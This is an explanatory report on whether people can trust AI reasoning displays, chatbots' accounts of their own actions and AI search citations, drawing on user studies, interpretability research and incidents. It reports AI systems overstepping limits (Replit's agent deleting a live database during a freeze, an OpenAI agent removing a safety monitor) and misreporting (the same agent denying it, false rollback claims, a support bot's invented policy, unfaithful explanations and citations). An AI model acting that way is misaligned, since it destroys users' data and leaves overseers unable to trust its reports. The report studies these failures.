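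Park and colleagues warn of "blind trust", which seems too strong for these results. Average trust was below the midpoint of the scale in every condition, even when the reasoning was sound. Readers also trusted the system less when they noticed bad reasoning. Those who noticed a planted error rated their trust at 1.99 on average, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it, which was almost the same as for reasoning without an error. But the researchers asked about errors before anything else, which would make most people read more carefully than they usually do.

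### Confident wording, length and inconsistency

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Participants reported an error 40.5% of the time when it used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", 47.0% when the wording was neutral, and 50.4% when it used hedges such as "might". These rates appear to include reasoning without a planted error, so some of the drop with confident wording may be due to fewer false alarms, although the effect was strongest for omissions. Agreement and trust hardly changed, so a survey of users' trust would not have detected the effect.

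Longer explanations can also make people more confident in a model's answers without making the answers more accurate, as Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know*. With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. But in Palod's experiment, where the chain of thought was usually by far the longest text, people who read it accepted no more wrong answers than those who read nothing.

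An explanation that contradicts itself can help users, because they can see the contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. If a chatbot dates a treaty to 1848 in one paragraph and 1852 in another, at least one must be wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether its answer was right or wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Providing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers.

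A contradiction in an explanation is only a rough sign that the answer is wrong, since a right answer can come with a muddled explanation and a wrong one with a consistent explanation. Developers may also remove this sign by accident if they train a model to write smoother explanations without making its answers more accurate. Users would then see fewer contradictions but get just as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues recommend that developers test explanations for their effect on reliance, not only for fluency and user satisfaction.

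### Thinking displays that change the impression a chatbot makes

Some chatbots display statements about their intentions, such as aiming to be supportive, as well as reasoning about the answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people described two personal problems to a chatbot, one about a habit and one about their feelings. About two thirds of them saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the advice, with a statement that stressed either empathy or expertise.

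OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote this statement and the advice from separate prompts, and the advice prompt was the same in every group, so the displayed thinking played no part in producing the advice. When one participant felt guilty about rarely seeing her parents, the displayed thinking included a promise of evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies. The advice was to set aside time each week for calls or visits.

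The statements still affected how people saw the chatbot. People who read the empathetic version rated the chatbot's emotional responsiveness at 49 out of 100, compared with 35 among those who saw no thinking, and also found it warmer. The expert version raised a combined score for understanding and trust from 62 to 72, though only one of the four questions behind that score was about trust. The five-second wait may also have contributed, because people without the panel didn't have it. Cox and colleagues found no significant effect on how competent or respectful the chatbot seemed, or on whether people wanted to use it again.

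One participant wrote that seeing the chatbot's thoughts "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". There were no sources, but the researchers had told GPT-4o to write that its advice would rest on reliable knowledge. Other participants were disappointed when such an impressive introduction led to a short, ordinary suggestion. The study didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice or whether the advice was good, so it shows that displayed thinking can change users' impressions, but not that it leads to worse decisions.

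### Making a chain of thought easier to follow

A better layout might help when raw reasoning is too long to read. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a tool that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide DeepSeek R1's chain of thought into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and to summarise each one. The user sees the phases as blocks or along a timeline and can click through to the original text. This avoids one weakness of ordinary reasoning summaries, because a reader who doubts a summary can check it against the original.

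Eighteen people each examined three chains of thought, one as plain text and one in each of two new visual layouts. They found the visual layouts easier to use, and 17 of the 18 preferred them. They also described the model's strategy better, with a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text. When they estimated how much of the text consisted of checking, their median error fell from 14.6 percentage points with plain text to 0.3 with the visual layouts, but this improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the tool displays that share on the screen.

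The study can't show whether the layouts help people catch wrong answers, because its questions were too easy. With plain text, 17 of 18 participants correctly judged whether the model's answer was right, and with the two visual layouts 17 and 16 did. In one question, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the reader has to find the total. Most people can do that sum without looking at the reasoning.

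Participants did learn something about the displayed reasoning. Checking and revision made up 65% of the steps for the clip problem and 88% for a reading question, and one participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems early and spent the rest of the time going over them. But Felder and colleagues acknowledge that their tool does not test whether the reasoning matches the computation, and its labels are another model's interpretation.

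A more informative display doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows a model's claims about scientific papers next to the evidence for them. The 26 participants reported significantly less trust in the model when they used the interface, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less. Some had little time to edit the model's answers, which would have limited what they could do about any problems they noticed.

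### When showing the reasoning helps

As in the maze experiments, people seem to benefit when the display gives them something they can check with less work than solving the problem, such as a calculation to redo or a contradiction between two sentences. An argument against the answer may also show them where to look. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) takes the same view, and separately measures whether people can follow the reasoning, find a flaw in it and adjust their trust. Measuring these separately is sensible because the ReTrace participants got better at describing the reasoning but showed no sign of getting better at judging the answer.

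This account doesn't fit one result from Palod's experiment. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, those who saw the chain of thought judged correctly 58.9% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer. Those who saw the chain of thought may have checked a few steps, or noticed hesitation and confusion in the text. If they relied on hesitation, the benefit would disappear with a model that sounded equally sure of everything.

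All of these experiments were short. Participants judged one case in Park's study and eight in Palod's, which took about 20 minutes. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day for a year might learn which signs of trouble to look for, or stop opening the reasoning panel. The stakes were also low, at 25 cents per judgement in Palod's study. Half of the answers in that study were wrong, an error rate that would soon put most people off a real product.

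Records of real conversations cover longer use and real problems, but as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they mostly don't show what users believe or go on to decide, only what they type next. A company could get around this when it can later see how a decision turned out. For example, the maker of a programming assistant could show the reasoning to a random half of its users and compare how often each half accepts code that then fails its tests.

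These experiments also did not test the most direct question for users of these products, which is whether people make different decisions when the same answer comes with a faithful or an unfaithful chain of thought. The explanations in Palod's study came from different sources, but nobody measured how well R1's own text matched the process that produced its answers.

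## Chatbots asked why they did something

Besides reading the reasoning a chatbot displays, users can ask it why it gave an answer or took an action. The reply is a post-hoc explanation, but it is written in the first person and reads like a first-hand account. In January 2026, several large news organisations treated such replies as a company's account of its own failure.

### Grok's apology

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where anyone can ask it a question or have it alter a photograph. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and girls in pictures, and it often did. On December 31, someone asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and it wrote one. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), The Daily Beast and others recorded what Grok posted when people raised the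 subject in different ways.

| What the user wanted | What Grok posted |
|---|---|
| A heartfelt apology (December 31) | "I deeply regret an incident"; "a failure in safeguards" |
| A defiant non-apology (by January 7) | "It's just pixels"; "Deal with it" |
| To know whether it had made such images of minors (January 1) | "I've reviewed recent interactions"; "isolated cases" |
| To complain about the images (January 2) | "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" |
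| Not reported (January 2) | "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis" |

The first two rows amount to a crude counterfactual test. The request changed and the regret disappeared, so the regret came from the request.

Reuters reported the replies of January 1 and 2 as news and attributed them to Grok in *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026). The article also reported that xAI answered Reuters' request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies". The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked xAI whether a spokesperson or the AI had written the post, and got the same reply.

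Other outlets went further. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls", one of several that Molloy (2026) collected in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* called the replies an "admission" and said that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility", although a user had told Grok to apologize. A subheading in The Guardian began "xAI says", according to Ball (2026) in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, but xAI had issued no such statement.

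Ball thinks the error started when Reuters took the apology for a company statement. That may not be quite right. An early version of the Reuters story, published by the Canadian channel CP24, quotes other replies but not the apology, so some outlets may have found the apology on X themselves. The mistake is much the same either way, since all these texts were a chatbot's replies to individual users.

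Reuters rewrote the story under a new headline, *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). The new version no longer quotes Grok about its own conduct. Instead, reporters counted 102 attempts by users to have Grok put people in bikinis during ten minutes on January 2. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases. The copy in the Malaysian newspaper The Star has no note about the changes. Techdirt reported that most of the misleading headlines elsewhere were still online on January 7.

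### How Grok's account compares with the facts

Later reporting bears on three claims in Grok's replies. One was that the images of minors were "isolated cases". *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days from December 31, and that at least 1.8 million of them probably sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, which suggests more than 23,000 in all. Most of these images came after Grok's January 1 reply, so the claim may have been true when Grok posted it, but anyone who relied on it would have badly misjudged the problem.

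The claim that "we" were "urgently fixing" the lapses is harder to judge. On January 6, Wired reporters watched Grok publish at least 90 images of women in swimwear or partly undressed in under five minutes. X limited image creation to paying users on January 8. On January 14 it announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Still, an xAI employee had replied to a complaint on January 1 that the team was looking into tighter guardrails, as Gold reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. Grok can search posts on X and might have found this reply, but it might equally have produced what companies usually write in such situations, and a reader couldn't tell which.

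xAI has not published a technical explanation of the cause, but people with knowledge of the company told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had pushed back against guardrails for Grok, and that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. If they are right, "lapses in safeguards" is misleading. It suggests that adequate protections briefly failed, so a reader would have looked for a fault to repair rather than a decision someone at the company had made.

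### A support bot and a coding agent

In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. One customer wrote to support, and "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to Fortune. "Sam" explained that Cursor "is designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions.

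Sam was a bot, and the policy didn't exist. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that customers could use several machines and that the company was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the problem. The cause appears to have been a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes a report in The Register that the bug created unwanted login sessions on slow connections.

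This customer had asked about the product's behaviour rather than the chatbot's, but the bot's answer was still an explanation of why something had happened. It was highly plausible, because many software companies do limit the number of devices. It also presented a fault as a rule, so a customer who believed it would pay for a second subscription or leave instead of reporting the fault and waiting for a repair.

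A third case involved an agent, a system that carries out a task by running commands itself. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an American software investor, was building an app with an agent from the programming company Replit. He described on X how it had deleted the app's live database during a freeze on changes. When he asked it to explain, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". It also told him he couldn't recover the data by rolling the database back to an earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

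The statement about the rollback was false, and Lemkin could show that by pressing a button. There is no such check for "panicked", a word a person might use to describe the same mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated the deletion as a design fault. The agent could change the live database while it was still developing the app, so the company announced that it would automatically keep development and live databases separate. Lemkin would have learned more from knowing about the agent's access to the live database than from any description of its state of mind.

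### What such an answer can draw on

If a user asks a travel assistant why it recommended a hotel near the station, the model can draw on up to four things in its reply.

The first is the conversation. If she mentioned an early train, the model can find that there and cite it. The product may also pass the model logs, which might record that a search returned only three hotels with free rooms. The model has also learned from a great deal of text, including a lot about why people choose hotels and some about how AI systems work. Finally, it might have some access to its own internal states, the numbers it computed while processing the request, which led it to pick this hotel.

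Only the last of these is introspection. Anyone with the same conversation and logs could work out the rest, so one useful check is to give that material to a different model and ask why the first one recommended the hotel. If the second model gives the same reason, the first model's reply is no evidence of introspection, though it could still be a correct guess.

An answer built from the first three sources can easily be wrong. The early train is a good reason to stay near the station, but the model may have picked the hotel because it came first in the search results. The hint tests of written reasoning found that models can omit such influences even from text they write before answering.

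The incidents fit this description. Sam had the customer's email and a general idea of how software companies restrict accounts, but nothing in its answer suggests that it had records of the login system. Replit's agent could presumably read the commands it had run, which would help it report that it had deleted the database, but a command log can't show whether it panicked. In general, an agent with access to its records should be better at reporting what it did than why it did it. Even its reports of what it did can be false. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and later incorrectly claimed that it hadn't, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

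Questions about a model's training cause similar confusion. In a class action against Google, the publishers Hachette and Cengage cite a reply in which Gemini "confirmed" that its training data included N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. Ball objects that a model can't look up its training data, and concludes that Gemini is no better a source on its own training data than on Claude's or ChatGPT's. This goes slightly too far, because Gemini had also produced quotations from the novel, and a model that can quote a book at length has probably learned from it or from long extracts. Gemini's statement that the novel was in its training data adds nothing to the evidence from the quotations.

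The first-person wording of these replies isn't evidence of introspection either. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, told Ball that such wording is hard to avoid because models learn mostly from first-person text.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of itself with what happened inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by tracing which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another as it answered a question. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "a number close to 36".

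They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95 straight away. Two paths had run in parallel:

1. One path worked with approximate sizes. It combined something near 36 with something near 60 and arrived at a total in the low nineties.
2. The other path looked only at the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The two results determine the answer only when combined. Suppose the rough estimate is "between 88 and 97". Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and here it is 95.

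When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Nothing in the traced computation corresponded to carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but developed its own way of adding because it had to produce correct answers.

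The explanation is unfaithful, but a user can still use it to check the answer. It would mislead her only if she used it to predict the model's mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which has the correct last digit but is wrong in the tens. A model that combines a rough estimate of the answer with a last digit could make other mistakes, for example if its estimate were slightly too high or low.

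This example shows that a model can do something correctly, explain it fluently and be wrong about how it did it. But it is one calculation in one small model that is no longer current, and the model answered without writing out any steps. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and used that to get the answer, the same explanation might have been accurate. The tracing method is also imperfect because it relies on a simplified copy of the model. The researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

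### Planting a concept inside a model

To find out whether a model has any access to its internal states, researchers need to know what those states contain. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), put something there deliberately. The main experiment had four steps:

1. Record the model's internal activity when a prompt mentions a certain word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern that stands for the concept.
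2. Start a new conversation. Tell the model that researchers may insert a thought, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the pattern to the model's activity while it processes the question and writes its reply.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an inserted thought and identifies it correctly.

In the convincing cases, the model reported that something was unusual before it had written anything about the planted concept. If the concept had first made it write "bread", the model could have inferred from its own text that something was pushing it towards bread. Any reader could make the same inference, so it doesn't require introspection.

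Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when the researchers planted the pattern at the most favourable strength and location. The model didn't report the pattern when it was too weak, and gave confused replies when it was too strong. In 100 control trials with nothing planted, the model raised no false alarms.

These figures make a "yes" far more informative than a "no". Suppose researchers plant a concept in half of the trials. When the model reports nothing, the chance that they planted something only falls from 50% to

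(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

A "yes" is strong evidence in this setting, although 100 trials can't show that false alarms never happen. A model that raises false alarms 3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none in 100 trials. At that rate, a "yes" would be right 87% of the time if half the trials contained a planted concept, but only about 6% of the time if one in a hundred did, because even rare false alarms would then outnumber correct detections.

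Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the questions that users ask. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply, as if the model had chosen it, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But when the researchers also planted the matching concept in the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes gave a reason for choosing it.

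That result is some evidence of introspection, because the model's answer depended on its earlier internal activity and not only on the visible text. But the stated reason was made up, since the model had never chosen the word. A single reply can therefore contain a claim connected to the model's internal state and an explanation that isn't, and both may sound equally confident.

### What a user can conclude

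A chatbot's reports about itself can contain some information. Under some test conditions, Anthropic's models detected something inside themselves that they couldn't have read in the conversation. More capable models did better, so the ability may improve.

But the experiments don't justify believing a chatbot when it explains why it did something. Even under the best conditions, models succeeded only one time in five, and a user can't tell which reports are correct. The main experiment also tested something easier than explaining a decision. A model that correctly reports "bread" has identified a concept, but it hasn't shown that the concept caused any particular sentence. To explain the hotel recommendation, it would have to identify which of many influences mattered. And because researchers planted these concepts, models may be better or worse at detecting states that arise in ordinary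 use.

Even perfect introspection would not let a chatbot answer some questions. The cause of the logouts was in Cursor's login system, so Sam could not have found it by examining its own activity. Introspection also could not reveal xAI's decisions about safeguards. For such questions, a user needs a link to the written policy, a log entry or a person who knows the answer.

When the question is about the model's own choice, she can treat the explanation as a guess and run a counterfactual test. For the hotel, she could ask again in several new conversations, mentioning the early train in only some of them, and compare the answers. Lemkin ran a similar check when he tried the rollback, which recovered his data.

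### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

A customer who acts on a chatbot's false statement may lose money, and the company may refuse to compensate them, as happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline didn't allow retroactive claims and refused to refund the difference.

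Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" and called this "a remarkable submission". He ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt C$812.02 in damages and fees.

The ruling came from a tribunal that handles small claims in one Canadian province, and its decisions don't bind other courts. PYMNTS therefore goes too far in concluding that the ruling made companies liable for what their AI systems tell people on their behalf. But the tribunal's reasoning is persuasive, and it would apply equally to a customer who had paid for a second Cursor subscription because of Sam's email.

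A company can be responsible for its chatbot's statement even when the statement is false. Air Canada had to pay because its chatbot was wrong about the airline's policy. Similarly, xAI might be responsible for what Grok posts, but Grok's apology still wouldn't be evidence that anyone at xAI had reviewed the images or felt regret.

The headlines about Grok presented the chatbot as separate from its maker, much as Air Canada had tried to do. Molloy calls this "a gift to tech companies", because a bot that apologises draws attention away from the executives who decided how it would work. She suggested that reporters instead lead with the company's actual reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

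## Source citations in AI search answers

AI search products such as Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT's search mode look up web pages, write an answer and put links beside its sentences. Each link suggests that the sentence beside it came from the linked page.

Microsoft says outright that Copilot search will "provide you with the websites where it got its information", in a statement quoted in Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025). OpenAI was vaguer in a statement printed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, saying that ChatGPT helps people find content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution". Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that even "attribution" implies a cause, because to attribute something is to name what it came from.

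### How an answer gets its links

Most of these products use some form of *retrieval-augmented generation*, which has three steps:

1. A search engine finds pages related to the question, and software picks out a few passages.
2. A language model receives the question and the passages, and writes an answer.
3. The model adds links as it writes, or software adds them afterwards.

The model can also use information it learned in training. If someone asks for the capital of Germany, it can write "Berlin" without relying on any of the retrieved passages and then link to one that mentions Berlin. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*.

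Software that adds links after an answer is written may choose them without regard to where the claims came from. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) describes a simple rule that scores how closely the wording of each statement matches each source and adds a citation if the score is above 0.3. For models that were already good at citing, this rule produced worse citations than the models did. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing during writing with citing afterwards more broadly, and found a trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how often they are correct.

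Wallat and colleagues call links that come from a separate search after the answer "unfaithful to the model by design". That is slightly too strong, since the second search may return the page the model used, but the method does nothing to ensure it. Links that the model writes itself have a better chance of being faithful, though the model can also add these after it has written an answer. Command R+, which the company Cohere trained for this kind of work, first writes its answer without citations and then writes it again with them.

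### Existence, support and use

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, because it doesn't support the sentence that cites it, or because the model didn't use it. Only the third failure concerns faithfulness, and a reader can't detect it by opening the link.

Suppose an assistant answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and links to an encyclopedia article. The link works and the article states that Berlin is the capital, so the source exists and supports the answer. But if the model answered from memory and then picked the article because it contained the right words, it didn't use the article to produce the answer.

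A tester can check whether a model used the page it cites by changing a fact in the retrieved text, such as replacing "Berlin" with "Hamburg" throughout, and asking the question again. If the model now answers "Hamburg", it used the page. If it still answers "Berlin" and cites the same page, it answered from memory and cited a source that contradicts its answer.

The other way is to remove the page and see how much less likely the claim becomes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the formula:

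effect of the page = probability of the claim with the page − probability of the claim without it

If the model writes "Berlin" 99% of the time with the article and 98% of the time without it, the article's effect is one percentage point. The model clearly didn't need the article to write "Berlin", but it might still have used it, just as a user's likes may have influenced a feed that would have shown the same clip without them.

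Replacement avoids this problem, but a model that normally relies on the page may answer from its training data instead because "Hamburg" is obviously wrong. The tester would then conclude that the model never used the page, even though it did before the change.

### Links to pages that don't exist

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

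AI search tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong, Columbia Journalism Review reports. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 answers. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages.

These figures don't measure the share of bad links in ordinary answers, because the researchers asked for an address every time, even when the publisher had blocked the tool from reading its site. A tool that found nothing had to decline or guess. The researchers also ran each query only once, on products that have since been replaced. The test does show that several companies had released search tools that would give an address without checking that it worked, the easiest of the three checks to automate.

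### Pages that don't support the claim

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, checked whether the sources in AI answers to news questions supported the answers. The EBU and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants, and journalists rated 2,709 answers. An answer had a sourcing problem if its sources didn't support what it stated, if it gave no sources, or if it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify.

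| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing was the most common kind of significant problem, ahead of accuracy (20%). In an answer about China's exports, ChatGPT gave many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Perplexity attached nine links to an answer about the Gulf of Mexico's name but referred to only three of them in its text. One of the nine led to an article about a mumps outbreak.

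In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a broadcaster or other source without a matching link, while no other assistant did this in more than 4%. Each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the researchers suspect that Gemini followed this request in form only. People who don't ask for a particular outlet might see this less often. But 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to any specific page, so users had no cited page to check.

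The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. This is a reason to treat ratings of tone or context with caution, but it is hard to misjudge whether a page contains a particular number.

The assistants seem to have improved. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study to 37% in this one. The EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). A Polish research organisation repeated the study and presented similar results in January 2026 (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, 2026).

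A more recent British test had somewhat better results. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right but often incomplete or poorly sourced, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. For example, several chatbots gave an outdated rate for asylum seekers' weekly allowance, and some presented it as current.

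### Pages the model didn't use

Wallat and colleagues indirectly tested whether a model uses the documents it cites, by trying to get it to cite the wrong one. They had Command R+ answer questions from Wikipedia passages, then took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. The phrase is uninformative on its own, so a model that chose its citations by reading the documents should have ignored it. When the researchers asked again, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was picked at random, and 57% of the time if the system had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it before.

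The 57% figure comes from one version of the test on one model, but people have quoted it too broadly. *The Deterministic Horizon* applies it to "citations in current attributed RAG systems", and the original paper's abstract also suggests that reading. The figure shows that a few matching words can be enough for a model to cite a source, but not that the model had answered from memory, because the first citation may have been faithful before the researchers altered anything.

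*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

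On the question set that Wallat's team used, the planted words attracted 11% of citations in random documents, close to the team's own 12%. In relevant but uncited documents they attracted 14%, a quarter of the earlier figure. The two teams used different models and prompts, and chose the words differently. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every answer, while Wallat's team counted only those in which the cited phrase reappeared. On a set of questions about web pages, the rate was 2.9%.

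Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cited the document with nothing planted in it, a control that the first experiment lacked. This mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for some other statement. The model cited all of these without the planting and 79–90% of them somewhere in its answer after it, so the high rate can't be attributed to the planting.

The researchers also tested three search agents that others had built from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two were lured about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points but not a large improvement, so a company can't assume that a more accurate search assistant also cites more faithfully.

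### Replacing the facts

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran the replacement test on six open models with 800 questions. They took a fact, typically a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. The models repeated the original fact in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that could be decided. The rate was lowest for the smallest model and tended to rise with size within one model family, perhaps because larger models memorize more.

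The four largest models still included a citation in 89–100% of the answers they gave from memory, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Readers therefore can't infer from a link that the model looked anything up.

The size of the change affected the results:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory | Qwen2.5-14B answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
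| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

This suggests that the models sometimes rejected a date because it was implausible, which is the weakness of replacement described above. The smallest change therefore probably gives the best estimate of how often they ignore a page they have no reason to doubt. In a quarter of its records, the larger model gave both the altered date and the one in its memory, and flagged that the source seemed to be wrong, which is more useful to a reader.

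By this measure, most claims in the experiment came from the passages. That is fairly good news for citations, but all six models are small by current standards, and none is the system behind a major search product. Outsiders can't run the test on Copilot or ChatGPT because they can't edit the text those products retrieve. The companies could run it themselves and publish the results.

Abbas and colleagues looked for a test that wouldn't require asking the question again. Measuring the effect of removing a passage was a weak way to identify answers that came from the model's memory, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automated checks of whether a passage supports a claim identified these answers no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written.

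That explanation makes sense for ordinary use, since a page that agrees with the model's memory does support the claim, but it fits the experiment less well. In the 35 cases where Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, the cited passage never contained its answer, because the researchers had changed the date. A careful human reader would have noticed this. The checking software seems to have been bad at spotting wrong dates, which is a problem for any company that relies on it to check whether sources support claims.

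### Do people open the links?

Citations can help people catch mistakes only if they read the cited pages. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, a comment article in Press Gazette (Reeves, 2026), reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This figure is self-reported, so it may not match what users do, and it doesn't show whether they click to check a claim or to read more.

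People also seem to visit fewer pages when they get a written answer. Google users are almost half as likely to click on news links when an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, appears above the results, according to *Revealed*, a press release from the British think tank IPPR. That figure covers all news links, not just those cited in the summary. Some people may not click because the summary already gives them all they wanted, such as a football score.

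Some evidence suggests that citations raise trust even when nobody opens them. In a report quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, the BBC warned that people are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, "even if it’s incorrect". *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey that also links trust in AI answers to the news brands they name. But Kim and colleagues found in an experiment that providing sources made people rely less on wrong answers.

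The surveys concern which outlet an answer names, so they can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of having a link. An experiment could separate them by showing people the same right and wrong answers with no links, supporting links, or irrelevant links. If people accepted as many wrong answers with irrelevant links as with supporting ones, and more than with no links, then the presence of a citation would be persuading them, regardless of what it linked to.

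### Why an unfaithful citation can still be useful

The best argument for citations is that the user can check a claim without knowing anything about the model. A displayed chain of thought may contain a step she can verify, but to confirm a date or a visa rule she needs a source, such as a page from the embassy. A citation also lets her check with a click instead of doing her own search, unless the assistant buries the relevant page among 19 links, as Perplexity did in an answer about an earthquake.

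A citation can give readers a way to check a claim even if it was added afterwards, as when a scholar writes a sentence from memory and then looks up a reference. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) therefore goes too far when it warns that if models choose citations by shallow matching, these systems offer "only an illusion of verifiability". Abbas and colleagues argue that a page the model didn't use lacks the power to confirm its claim, but such a page can confirm the claim better than one the model copied from. If the model answered from memory and a reliable page happens to agree, the user may have two sources instead of one, whereas agreement with a page it copied adds nothing.

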